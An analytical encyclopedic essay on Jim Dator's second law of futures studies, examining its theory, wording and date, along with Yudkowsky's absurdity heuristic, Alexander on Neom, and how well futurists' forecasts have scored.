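# Dator's Second Law: Any Useful Idea About the Future Should Appear Ridiculous

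## What Dator wrote and the theory behind it

Dator's second law is a maxim from futures studies that any useful idea about the future should appear to be ridiculous. Its author, Jim Dator, is a political scientist who taught for decades at the University of Hawaii at Manoa and directed the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies, which the state legislature created in 1971. He began working in the field at Virginia Tech in 1966 or 1967. In *The WFSF and I*, Dator (2005) recalled searching libraries for anything that seemed to deal with the future because he had to build his own curriculum. Futures studies is the academic field that studies people's ideas about the future and works out alternative futures, without claiming to predict one. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* entry, the older names "futurology" and "futuristics" were associated with a hope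 of predicting accurately by mathematical means, which faded after frequent failures.

### Three laws, half in jest

In his short essay for newcomers, *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, Dator set out three laws of the future, which he said he had framed "somewhat jokingly". Each is a classroom slogan followed by a few lines of argument, which are the part worth testing. The second law relies on the other two.

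Dator's first law is that "the future" cannot be predicted because it does not exist. But people do have images of the future, which they act on and researchers can study. These images differ between groups, often conflict within one person, and change with events. Dator therefore proposed forecasting several alternative futures and helping people envision the ones they would prefer, both before strategic planning begins.

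Dator's reason for the first law, that the future does not exist, is less convincing than the law itself. Next year's eclipses do not exist yet either, and astronomers predict them to the minute. He gives a better reason near the start of the essay, where he says that society is not a gigantic machine whose later states anyone could calculate, so nobody can precisely predict more than trivial things about it. This is also why he wrote "useful" rather than "correct" in the second law, since he thinks nobody can establish in advance that an idea about the future is correct.

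Dator credits his third law to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian philosopher of media: "We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us." Inayatullah (2013), a former student, remembered it in *Learnings From Futures Studies* from Dator's introductory course in 1976. Dator read it as a theory of social change. New tools let people do things they could not do before, the new behaviour produces new values, and these conflict with values formed around older tools. Dator (2017), in *Manoa's images of the futures*, gave writing as an example. Customs that had served oral cultures failed once people could write things down, and institutions based on handwriting then dominated for thousands of years, until the printing press displaced them.

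Dator called technology the basis of social change, but his theory is not strict technological determinism. He added that values and institutions, once technology has made them possible, develop on their own, and that population, politics, economics and individual choices all play significant roles. His later commentary, *Riding the Waves That Exist Now*, describes technology more softly as "a major driver". This weaker claim is enough for the second law, which requires only that technology often changes values and that people judge what they hear by the values they already have.

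### From ridiculous to normal

Dator attached four corollaries to the second law, and the first contains the causal argument. New technologies permit new behaviour and values, which challenge beliefs based on older technologies. Much of what will characterise the future is therefore novel and unsettling when people first hear of it. It seems "obscene, impossible, stupid, 'science fiction', ridiculous" to them, then becomes familiar and eventually normal. People ridicule it at first because they judge a later way of living by values that fit the present one.

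The mobile phone illustrates Dator's whole sequence. *The Futurist's Dilemma*, on The Technium, discusses a clip from a 1964 BBC programme in which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke suggested that people would one day be able to call a man without knowing whether he was in Tahiti, Bali or London. Clarke assured viewers that he was "perfectly serious", so he evidently expected them to doubt it. At the time a telephone number belonged to a house or an office, and a caller who had no idea where someone was had no number to dial. Mobile phones attached the number to the person. Behaviour changed next, as people rang each other in the street and left the meeting place open until they were nearly there. Values changed last, and being out of reach, which had been normal for anyone who left the house, came to need an excuse. Hardly anyone now finds this remarkable. In the same clip, however,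 Clarke said that people would no longer commute in cities, and they still do. One success chosen in hindsight doesn't show how often odd ideas complete the sequence.

Dator's next corollary is that the future which the public, or even professionals, consider most likely is often one of the least likely. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, Dator (1996) argued that planners arrive at their "most likely" future by extending existing trends, which sudden events, long cycles and wholly new developments then disrupt. A simple calculation shows that such a future can be improbable, but not that it is one of the least likely. Suppose a plan assumes that ten independent trends will all continue, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten continue is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the planners' future will probably not arrive. But it is still more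 likely than any single alternative. For example, a future in which one named trend breaks and the other nine continue has a chance of only about 4 per cent. Dator would need a further argument to show that the expected future is one of the least likely. By 2017 he had abandoned the ranking on which this corollary depends, telling an audience in Brussels that there is neither a "most likely" future nor a "least likely" one.

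One of the other two corollaries is that futurists who expect to be useful should expect people to ridicule them and, at first, to reject their ideas. Dator conceded that some of the ideas may deserve it. His own forecast that campus universities would hardly outlast the 1990s may be one of them. The other corollary is that decision-makers and the public should expect useful information about the future to be unconventional, often shocking or offensive, and seemingly ridiculous. Dator added that futurists have the additional burden of making the idea "plausible and actionable" by marshalling evidence and writing alternative scenarios of how it might develop. The one-line version of the law, which is the one most people encounter, omits this duty.

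### Emerging issues

Dator was thinking of emerging issues, which are possible developments that are barely visible today, have no precedent or past trend to extrapolate from, and could matter greatly. The 1996 paper contrasts them with two kinds of trends. Some trends continue the present and the past, and people can follow them using experience, science and history. These trends fill most strategic plans. Other trends are cyclical and so slow that nobody alive has been through one, though old records or a mathematical technique may reveal them. Dator held that emerging issues are "by far the most important" for understanding the next thirty years and beyond.

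The ranking follows from the third law. If new tools reshape behaviour, the largest changes will begin where there is no past data to extrapolate from. A second reason is that people can still steer or stop a development that has barely begun, whereas a mature problem already has budgets, staff and defenders. In *Dogs don't bark at parked cars*, a keynote in Turku, Finland, Dator (1993) compared political debate to a picnic on a beach, where everyone sits with their backs to the ocean and worries about ants in the sandwiches while tsunamis approach.

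The method for finding such issues came from Graham Molitor, an American forecaster who, by Inayatullah's account, invented it in the 1960s. It is based on the assumption that public problems grow along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. Evidence is much scarcer at the bottom of the curve than at the top, so Dator sent his students to look among marginal and unpopular people as well as in journals. They then wrote each finding as a flat statement, without explanation and usually with a date, to provoke disbelief. Evidence and scenarios came afterwards.

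Inayatullah practised this as an intern in the Hawaii courts, in a research programme that Dator had persuaded the courts' director to begin. Interns and senior court officials met regularly to discuss the rights of robots, the possible collapse of the Hawaii judiciary, and what new neuroscience might mean for prisons. The programme ended in the early 1990s, but Inayatullah counts thirty-two American states that eventually started judicial foresight commissions. Such wide imitation is good evidence that court officials valued the exercise, though weaker evidence that the strange ideas were useful, since the interns also did conventional quantitative research on crime, attorneys and judges' pay.

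In his later commentary, Dator derived the second law directly from the definition of an emerging issue. Most people do not see or know about such issues, he argued, so they tend to ridicule and reject a futurist who raises one. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain the ridicule, because people meet many unfamiliar ideas with indifference or polite interest. They laugh when an idea conflicts with something they already believe, and only the argument about tools and values explains why ideas about the future so often do.

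### "Useful", "ridiculous" and "should"

Dator's essay does not define the law's important words, but his practice indicates what they mean. He wrote in 1996 that his work in futures studies had always been driven by the need to be useful to ordinary people and elite decision-makers, without playing the soothsayer for them. A useful idea, then, is one that changes what someone prepares for or decides, even if it does not come true.

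This definition supplies a simple argument for the law. An idea that everybody accepts is usually in the plans already, so repeating it changes nothing. There are exceptions, because people also neglect things they know. In 2016 Dator complained to the magazine Hawaii Business that North Carolina made it illegal to use forecasts of sea-level rise in coastal-zone decisions and allowed only historical data. Few oceanographers would have found such a forecast ridiculous, yet it could have changed many building permits.

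"Ridiculous" describes a listener's reaction, not a property of the idea, as Dator's wording, "appear to be", suggests. The same idea can therefore be ridiculous to a legislator and routine to an oceanographer, or ridiculous in one decade and dull in another. Jesse Souki, a Honolulu official with a master's degree from the Hawaii centre, gave the magazine the example of someone in the 1960s hearing that people would wear wrist computers as powerful as the mainframes of the day. It also follows that a false idea can provoke the same reaction as easily as a true one.

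"Should" is the slipperiest of the three, because it has at least three readings and Dator moved between them.

- As a prediction about reactions, it means that people will probably scoff at first at ideas that turn out to be useful. This is an empirical claim, and a record of past reactions could refute it.
- As a test for listeners, it means that an idea which makes nobody scoff is not useful. Dator used it this way when he taught scanning: if an audience nods in agreement, he held, the thing is already a trend or a recognised problem. Such a test can throw ideas out. It cannot vouch for the ones that remain.
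- As advice to speakers, it means that futurists ought to bring the provocative idea and accept the laughter.

Dator's theory gives most support to the prediction. The advice is easy to follow badly, as a story of Inayatullah's suggests. At a meeting of European and Southeast Asian officials, he put forward "eating meat as child abuse" as an emerging issue. One delegate got so angry that he began poking Inayatullah and insisting that his own children were healthy. Inayatullah explained that the exercise was meant to make the man think about disruptive events in his organisation, not the future of food. He concluded that the method works, but so far it had only caused offence, which is easy to do. He was confident that the benefit would come "down the road", but he names no decision that the organisation changed.

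### Wording and date

Dator has worded the law in several ways. In the essay, he writes "any useful idea about the futures", using the plural he prefers. Hawaii Business reports that he likes to remind students of the law using the words "any useful statement". That wording suits the law rather well, because a statement has an audience and an idea may not. In his Brussels keynote, Dator made a more important change by limiting the law to "a rapidly changing society". His theory requires this limit. He said in the same speech that for tens of thousands of years, past, present and future seemed the same, and the best people to ask about the future were the old. In a society like that, useful ideas about the future would sound like common sense. Anyone who quotes the law without the condition is claiming more than Dator's reasoning supports.

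The date is harder to settle. The Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies' *Publications* lists the essay under a file name ending in 1995. The credit line in Springer's reprint, Dator (2019), *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, gives its source as a foreword for Richard Slaughter's *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies* (1996). The version that circulates is a later revision, since it lists books from 1997 and 2002 among its sources. In it Dator also mentions forty years of teaching futures studies, which, counted from his time at Virginia Tech, gives a date of about 2006 or 2007. He announces "two basic things" to understand about the future but then lists three laws, so he may have added one while revising, though nothing shows which.

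It is therefore unclear whether the 1996 foreword contained the second law. In his 1993 Turku keynote, Dator called McLuhan's line his favourite quotation for expressing what tools do to people. In a paper from the same month, the one published in 1996, he ranked emerging issues first and listed a willingness "to be ridiculed, laughed at" among the attributes of a good futurist. Neither text contains the maxim. The premises were therefore in place by 1993, and the law was in print in its familiar form by about 2007, possibly a decade earlier. By 2009 "ridiculous" had become something of a signature word for Dator, and he used the title of an essay in the Journal of Futures Studies to ask whether futures studies was itself a ridiculous idea.

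### Clarke and Voros

Clarke expressed much of this idea before Dator. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962) he wrote that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible, which others later called Clarke's second law. His first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who declares something impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke came even closer to Dator at the start of the 1964 broadcast, when he said that a prediction that sounds reasonable is probably wrong, because the future will be fantastic, and that nobody would believe a traveller who came back with the truth about it. The Technium states this more strongly, as a dilemma in which believable predictions are wrong and correct ones are unbelievable.

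In that strict form the claim is false, since demographers and engineers often make believable predictions that come true. These counterexamples don't apply to Dator's version because he was talking about usefulness rather than accuracy, which he thinks nobody can have. It is also unclear whether he took anything from Clarke, since the essay credits McLuhan and doesn't mention Clarke.

The Australian futurist Joseph Voros used a cone-shaped diagram to sort judgements about the future in *On examining Preposterous! futures*, a post on the blog The Voroscope from about the end of 2015. Probable futures are those people think likely, usually because of current trends. Plausible futures fit the present understanding of how the world works, and possible ones would depend on knowledge nobody has yet, as a warp drive would. Voros added preposterous futures, which people judge impossible or say will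 never happen. He drew this category from Clarke's second law and Dator's, and proposed calling the line between the possible and the preposterous the "Clarke-Dator Boundary".

Voros read Dator's law as a test of novelty: an idea that does not appear ridiculous is not new enough. He wrote that when listeners say "never", the idea has usually contradicted an unspoken assumption, so it is useful to find that assumption and ask whether it still holds. Clarke's viewers in 1964 assumed that a telephone number belongs to a place, which was true then because of how telephones were wired.

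## How the law answers "that's absurd"

People often reject a strange forecast as absurd without examining it. The mental shortcut behind this reaction is to judge a claim improbable because it sounds absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the risks of AI, called it the absurdity heuristic in the blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). Dator told futurists to expect this reaction, which implies that it alone is no reason to drop an idea. How good that advice is depends on how often people who call a forecast absurd are right.

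Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. With the absurdity heuristic, the less an event resembles what normally happens, the less likely people think it is. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) retells the best-known demonstration of the representativeness heuristic, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told 88 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had worried about discrimination and marched against nuclear power, and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. Eighty-nine per cent went by resemblance and ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which cannot be right because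 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The heuristic usually serves people well. Eggs do not unscramble themselves, nearly everything people drop falls, and most claims to the contrary are false. Yudkowsky therefore used a separate term, absurdity bias, for the error of trusting the heuristic where it does not work or where better evidence exists. He also suspected that people react more strongly when an absurdity would wreck a plan or suggests cheating. For example, a man who says he saw a little blue man in the street seems odd, but you would suspect him of cheating if he said the little blue man would bring you a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet. Yudkowsky was thinking about this difference because technology forecasts seemed to him to meet unusually violent objections.

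### Balloons, medicine and the radio telephone

The bias is easiest to see where people know the underlying law and ignore it. Anyone can work out that a helium balloon must rise, even though most things fall. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms and a cubic metre of helium less than 0.2, so a balloon of that size can lift up to about a kilogram, including its own skin. Once someone has done this calculation, the oddness of an object rising should no longer be a reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky thought people still find the result hard to believe until they see the balloon go up.

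His historical example is the trial of Lee de Forest, the American inventor of the Audion, an early vacuum tube. In 1913 the federal government prosecuted de Forest and several associates in New York for using the mail to defraud buyers of stock in his Radio Telephone Company. In *Father of Radio*, de Forest (1950) wrote that the prosecutor complained he had promised to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Within two years, engineers were telephoning by radio from Washington to Paris. People who knew the field already had good reason to think this was possible. According to Lewis (1991), in *Empire of the Air*, Morse signals from Ireland were a standard test for receivers on the American coast, and Reginald Fessenden had broadcast speech and music from Massachusetts in 1906.

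Yudkowsky's short version leaves out most of the case. The prosecutor's words come from de Forest's own memoir, written more than thirty-five years later. The Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912) listed the charges as telling investors that dividends came from commercial profits and making false statements about the radio telephone's commercial value. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) reported that the prosecution's opening speech was about dividends paid out of stock sales, and the article didn't mention the Atlantic.

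The fraud was also real. Lewis found that only $345,694 of the $1,507,505 in stock sold reached the companies, about 23 cents in the dollar. De Forest knew that a message the Chicago station had supposedly received from Paris and relayed to a Milwaukee newspaper came from a telegraph office four blocks from the newsroom. The jury acquitted him in the first hours of 1914 but convicted the company's president and its stock salesman. An investor who laughed at the idea of talking to Paris and kept his money would have been better off financially, even though he was wrong about radio.

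Absurdity bias can also occur when people have evidence but can't do an exact calculation. Yudkowsky's example was studies which, in his reading, show that medical spending beyond what people already receive has no net effect on health. People show absurdity bias if they reject such a result only because everyone knows that medicine cures, without looking for flaws in the studies. This example is weaker than the balloon, because studies can have flaws that the physics of buoyancy does not, and a surprising result is a fair reason to look for them.

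### Where Dator and Yudkowsky meet

Yudkowsky's remaining case matters most for long-range forecasts. People who call a forecast absurd assume that the future will look like the present, but over a long enough period it doesn't. Yudkowsky writes that the future is "unstable in its surface rules over fifty-year intervals". Dator's view is very close to this, and his argument about tools and values also gives a cause for the instability, which Yudkowsky's post doesn't.

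A commenter on the post objected that Yudkowsky had skipped the interesting question of which aspects of the world stay stable, and for how long. Some stay stable for decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. They chose these subjects for their slow rate of change, less than 25 per cent over 25 years. Someone who in 1997 thought it absurd that a particular border would move by 2022 was therefore usually right. Dator and Yudkowsky both argue mainly from things like telephones and table manners, which have been less stable than borders.

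The two men were also answering different questions. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a claim is probably true, while Dator cared whether an idea is useful. The ridicule Dator described includes moral offence as well as disbelief. De Forest's forecast sounded too good to be true, but it offended nobody's values. The delegate who poked Inayatullah over "eating meat as child abuse" was angry at what the idea implied about him as a father, and he might have been just as angry if he had thought the change quite likely. Better estimates of probability would have helped de Forest's prosecutor but done little for the delegate.

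Yudkowsky set a limit that Dator's essay does not. Many events of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, he wrote, but as far as anyone knows, none of them violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A forecaster can therefore reject a perpetual motion machine without worrying about being closed-minded. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists understood it in the 1850s. The law still holds because Einstein's equation E = mc² lets physicists count mass as a form of energy. A gram of uranium can release about as much heat as three tonnes of coal, and a careful Victorian physicist might have cited conservation of energy to argue that this was impossible. Known laws are a far better test of a forecast than first impressions, but people can still use them to rule out something real if they understand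 the law too narrowly.

### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky claims that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes. If he is right, people who dismissed yes-or-no forecasts as absurd would have done better to give each one a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

The logarithmic score can test this. A forecaster's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident errors produce large losses. Someone who gives an event a 1 per cent chance loses 4.61 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 per cent loses 0.69 either way. If a tenth of the events that people call absurd happen, the average loss from saying 1 per cent is 0.1 × 4.61 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.47. The table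 gives the average loss for three forecasts and three possible rates at which "absurd" events happen.

| Forecast for each "absurd" event | 2 per cent happen | 10 per cent happen | 20 per cent happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 10 per cent | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 50 per cent | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A person who says 1 per cent when the truth is 10 is penalized heavily, but still scores better than the coin unless about 15 per cent or more of the "absurd" events happen. A person who says 10 per cent stays ahead until about 27 per cent of them happen. Somebody who says zero has an infinite loss after a single miss. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore right about ruling things out, since he wrote of actual outcomes that people had considered too absurd to discuss, but it doesn't show that mild doubt is a mistake. One commenter made a similar distinction between two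 uses of "absurd". The first is an impression that something is implausible, which is some evidence against it. The second is a verdict that its chance is under one in a hundred or a thousand, which the commenter said that impression alone can never justify for a distant forecast.

People do give such verdicts too freely. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft describes a 1977 experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right only 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Their average loss on the logarithmic score was about 1.25 at 100 to 1 and at least 1.38 at the higher odds, much worse than if they had given even odds every time. But the questions were about existing statistics, so the results don't show how often absurd forecasts come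 true.

The same commenter objected that Yudkowsky was using a selected sample. People remember the things that once sounded absurd and then happened, such as radio telephony, and forget the ones that never did. The commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come true or nearly so, and doubted that flipping a coin would have beaten common sense across all the predictions made that year. The list doesn't settle the question either, because its writers presumably chose predictions they found believable. A proper test would need a record of everything people in 1900 called absurd, including ideas since forgotten, and neither side had one.

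The nearest evidence is a study of expert forecasts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Epstein (2019) reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, an article in The Atlantic, that 15 per cent of the events Tetlock's experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway. At almost exactly that rate, a 1 per cent forecast scores the same as a coin flip. However, Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. A forecaster who knew nothing would therefore give each outcome a third, and one who said 1 per cent would do worse than that once about 10 per cent of the events happened. By this measure Yudkowsky seems to be right. But on a ten-point scale "nearly impossible" may have meant more than 1 per cent, and if the experts' average was 5 per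 cent, they did slightly better than an even spread, scoring 0.49 against 0.51 (lower is better).

So the result depends on what the experts meant by their lowest ratings. Tetlock and colleagues complained that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and denied that the study showed experts were no better than chimps throwing darts. But most of the study's questions concerned events only one to five years away, and accuracy fell for more distant ones. Yudkowsky's claim may well be true of confident dismissals over fifty years, but nobody has shown it.

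### Alexander on Neom

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten defended the heuristic after he made fun of Neom, a vast development in north-western Saudi Arabia. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. His main argument was that this was absurd, and a reader asked whether he was showing a cognitive bias. Alexander replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that every argument rests on an appeal to absurdity somewhere. If he had calculated that The Line would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that against other Saudi projects, but only by assuming that they are not hiding some far better construction technology. Nobody can check every assumption, so everyone has to trust a sense of the absurd at some point, and a writer may as well stop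 where his readers already agree.

He did not think this settled what to do when thinking alone. A man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans has also stopped at a point that feels natural to him. Alexander found Yudkowsky's three cases true but of limited use, because they apply when somebody else has already supplied the facts, and the hard part is knowing when to go and look for them. He offered what he called parts of a mediocre answer:

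- Keep a record of predictions. If things you give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too soon.
- Reconsider when someone you trust objects and brings evidence.
- Now and then, check something thoroughly even though you are sure of it.
- Ask why the idea came up at all. Neom deserved some thought only because a government was promising to build it, so he needed to explain why a government would waste $500 billion. He blamed a megalomaniac king and officials afraid to object, and admitted that he normally hates arguments of this kind.

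Record-keeping is the most useful of these because it gives people their own miss rate to compare with the 15 per cent in the coin-flip calculation. The regress argument shows that inquiry has to stop somewhere, but Alexander also needed to show that a first impression is a good place to stop. With The Line, it would have been easy to go further and make a rough estimate of the cost.

His verdict on Neom has held up so far. By April 2024, planners were reportedly cutting the first phase to 2.4 kilometres, according to MEED's *Neom officially cancels The Line tunnels contracts*. In May 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* that Neom had postponed further work until at least after 2030 and was redesigning the towers. Neom now expected up to 100,000 residents by 2030, down from the 1.5 million executives had once envisioned, and was putting its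 money into a port and sites for data centres. The head of the sovereign wealth fund that owns Neom denied cancelling anything, but a Reuters story in Gulf Times, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), quoted two sources saying that plans for a stadium inside The Line had been shelved indefinitely. In November, Matnazarov (2026) reported in the Uzbek news story *Saudiyaning 170 kilometrlik «oynavand shahri» endi talabga qarab quriladi* that The Line was still in the official plans, to be built in stages as demand requires, with no new completion date.

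Money explains part of this. Martin lists widening deficits and disappointing foreign investment alongside doubts about feasibility, and all of these came before the war with Iran made matters worse. But the absurdity heuristic also suits a project like Neom. Its planners had promised a first phase by 2030, and what builders can do with steel and glass rarely changes radically in ten years. People laughed at The Line because of its size and cost, which they could judge quite well by present standards.

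## Does the law excuse any outlandish claim?

Dator's law doesn't excuse outlandish claims. Dator claimed that if an idea about the future is useful, it will sound ridiculous. It doesn't follow that an idea that sounds ridiculous is useful, just as the fact that all dolphins live in water doesn't mean that everything living in water is a dolphin. An inventor who is laughed at for proposing a perpetual motion machine therefore can't use the law to treat the laughter as evidence that the machine works.

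Dator never claimed that every ridiculous idea about the future is useful. He conceded that some futurists' ideas deserve ridicule, and he made it the futurist's job to find the evidence. He wrote that even the useful ideas "may also be ridiculed", which implies that useless ones are too. Early in the same essay he denied that "anyone's guess is as good as anyone else's", and he warned readers not to believe any prediction uncritically, however eminent its source. Other futurists have been less careful. Voros ended his post on The Voroscope by inviting readers to explore the "vast territory of preposterousness", because some of the most important changes in history came from things people had thought preposterous. He didn't ask readers to believe such ideas, but his argument is one that cranks also use, since it cites a few successes without counting the failures.

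The best-known reply is by the astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Broca's Brain*, a book of essays first published in 1979. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he complained that people with borderline beliefs often answer criticism by pointing to geniuses who were ridiculed. People laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, he wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown", a character from American children's television. The quotation site WIST notes that people also attribute the line to the sceptics Martin Gardner and Michael Shermer, but Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* cites page 34 of the 1980 edition of Sagan's book.

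### Counting the useless ideas

Dator's law gives little reason to think an idea is useful just because people laugh at it. Suppose futurists put forward 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are useful, and Dator is nearly always right, so 18 of those 20 sound ridiculous at first. The chance that a ridiculous-sounding idea is useful then depends on how many of the 980 useless ideas also sound ridiculous, which the law doesn't cover.

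| Useless ideas that sound ridiculous | Ridiculous ideas that are useful | Sensible ideas that are useful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18 of 116 (15.5 per cent) | 2 of 884 (0.2 per cent) |
| 80 per cent | 18 of 802 (2.2 per cent) | 2 of 198 (1.0 per cent) |
| 95 per cent | 18 of 949 (1.9 per cent) | 2 of 51 (3.9 per cent) |

Ridicule is evidence that an idea is useful only if people laugh at a larger share of useful ideas than of useless ones. The base rate, the share of all ideas that are useful, is 2 per cent. If 80 per cent of useless ideas sound ridiculous, an idea that sounds ridiculous has a 2.2 per cent chance of being useful. If 95 per cent do, that chance is 1.9 per cent, and an idea that sounds sensible is twice as likely to be useful. Even if only 10 per cent do, most ideas that sound ridiculous are useless. The law fits all three rows equally well.

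Nobody knows how often ridiculous-sounding ideas prove useful, and the rate must vary from place to place. In a planning department most bad ideas are probably dull, because staff keep quiet about anything that might embarrass them, so an idea that makes colleagues laugh may deserve a second look. Most unsolicited theories sent to a physics department are wrong and sound wrong, so sounding ridiculous is very little reason to take one seriously.

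The law is more helpful as advice about where to search. In every row, 18 of the 20 useful ideas sound ridiculous, so a futurist who considers only sensible ideas will miss nine-tenths of the useful ones. If 80 per cent of the useless ideas also sound ridiculous, he will have to examine about 45 ridiculous ideas for each useful one he finds. That may well be worthwhile if a first look takes ten minutes and a useful idea could save a government years of trouble.

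### Dull forecasts that people used

In the table, only two useful ideas sound sensible. If there are many more, Dator's actual claim, that useful ideas should appear ridiculous, is wrong. The best argument for it is that an idea the listener already accepts changes no decision. But the futures programme he helped start in the Hawaii courts did some very ordinary forecasting that officials found useful.

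The courts' research programme lost credibility through its strangest idea, robot rights, but gained it through one of its dullest, caseload forecasts. McNally and Inayatullah wrote in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, an essay mainly about robot rights, that the robot work met "constant ridicule" and that people in government often questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for it. They also reported that the programme forecast caseloads. According to Inayatullah (1992), in *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies*, a shift of power inside the courts pushed the researchers away from issues such as robot rights and the secession of Hawaii and towards trends, including whether the courts would have enough resources if the caseload kept growing quickly. Administrators could use this work to justify budgets, which Inayatullah thought was critical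 in making the programme legitimate.

Carter Goble Associates' *Hawaii Judicial System Master Plan* (1989) made a more detailed forecast for the same courts, using ten models to project how many cases people would file and how many judges the state would need. No one would have found it ridiculous that a growing population brings more cases, but the state needed to know how many courtrooms to build, and past growth gave no simple answer. Family Court filings rose from 16,055 to 22,854 between 1973 and 1979, while the number of judges stayed at about nine. In the Circuit Court, filings rose from about 9,000 to 14,000 between 1973 and 1987, and the number of judges nearly doubled, from 14 to 27. The consultants discarded models that lacked "intuitive validity" or failed their other criteria. They were, in effect, throwing out forecasts that sounded wrong, and the remaining ones became the basis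 for the state's plan for court buildings.

People can therefore accept an idea in general and still not know the number they need for a decision. Dator might reply that caseloads are a trend, and he always thought emerging issues mattered more over thirty years. That is fair, but it limits the law to emerging issues, and he wrote "any useful idea". A better objection is that helping a bureaucracy justify its budget may do nothing for the people who appear in court.

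### Can a false idea be useful?

Many futurists think an idea can be useful without coming true. io9's *The Point Of Futurism Isn't To Make Accurate Predictions* quotes the futurist Joseph Coates, who said that being right matters less than being useful and that "The ultimate purpose is to change people's minds." Niederman, in *Why Future Studies Provides a Critical Opportunity for the IS Discipline*, gives the example of the year-2000 bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits. Some people forecast that the world's energy grids would all fail on 1 January 2000. The grids kept working, and Niederman argues that the forecast may have prompted the billions of dollars of spending that prevented the failure. He also points out that if a team writes 15 different scenarios, at least 14 of them won't happen, so counting misses is a poor way to judge the exercise.

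The grid forecast was useful only if the grids would have failed without the repairs. If the software had been harmless, the repairs would have wasted money. So truth still matters, but the claim to check is what would happen if nobody acted. Investigators could check it by comparing organisations that repaired their software with similar ones that didn't. They could judge a set of scenarios by whether the plans based on it coped with what happened.

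Coates's standard is too low, because fraud changes people's minds too. De Forest's stock salesmen persuaded many people to buy shares in his radio companies, and the buyers would have been better off dismissing the claims. A useful idea has to improve a decision, and an improvement that comes from luck shouldn't count for much. Columbus, whom Sagan listed among the ridiculed, badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and the scholars who doubted him were right about it. His error was useful to the Spanish crown only because the Americas happened to lie on his route.

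If "useful" is defined loosely enough, nobody can refute the law. Its defenders can say that a failed forecast at least made people think, and that a successful dull one was not really an idea about the future. Inayatullah admitted that there is no way to measure an increase in "future awareness", a benefit futurists often promise. With a stricter definition, researchers could test the law. They could record how an audience reacts to a hundred ideas, wait some years, and then have judges who don't know the reactions identify which ideas improved a decision. If half of the useful ones had seemed sensible, the law would be false. The judges would also need to identify the useless ideas, or nobody could tell which row of the table was closest to the truth.

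### Dator's campus forecast

One of Dator's own forecasts shows that an idea can be ridiculous, well argued and wrong. In the paper he wrote in 1993 and published in 1996, Dator said he would be delighted if campus-based higher education continued forever, but he did not expect it to survive "even the 1990s, and certainly not much beyond". Electronic communication was making knowledge cheap and available anywhere, so he agreed with those who saw the future of higher education as a network instead of a place. He also thought publicly financed universities were too expensive and labour-intensive for heavily indebted governments.

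More than thirty years later, the campuses are still open, including the one where Dator taught. He was right that knowledge would become cheap and easy to reach, but he didn't explain why students who could get it elsewhere would stop wanting degrees, laboratories and each other's company. His forecast could still have been useful to a university that took it as a reason to try online teaching early, though one that stopped repairing its lecture halls because of it would have regretted doing so. Finding the forecast ridiculous would not have helped a university choose between these responses.

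### How past futurists scored

The campus forecast is a single miss, and systematic scorings are better evidence about futurists in general. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes how a researcher named Albright scored 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made for the year 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was in the top two grades.

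Scorers can disagree widely about how accurate the same person's predictions were. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86 per cent. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found 7 per cent of its predictions accurate. Luu also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

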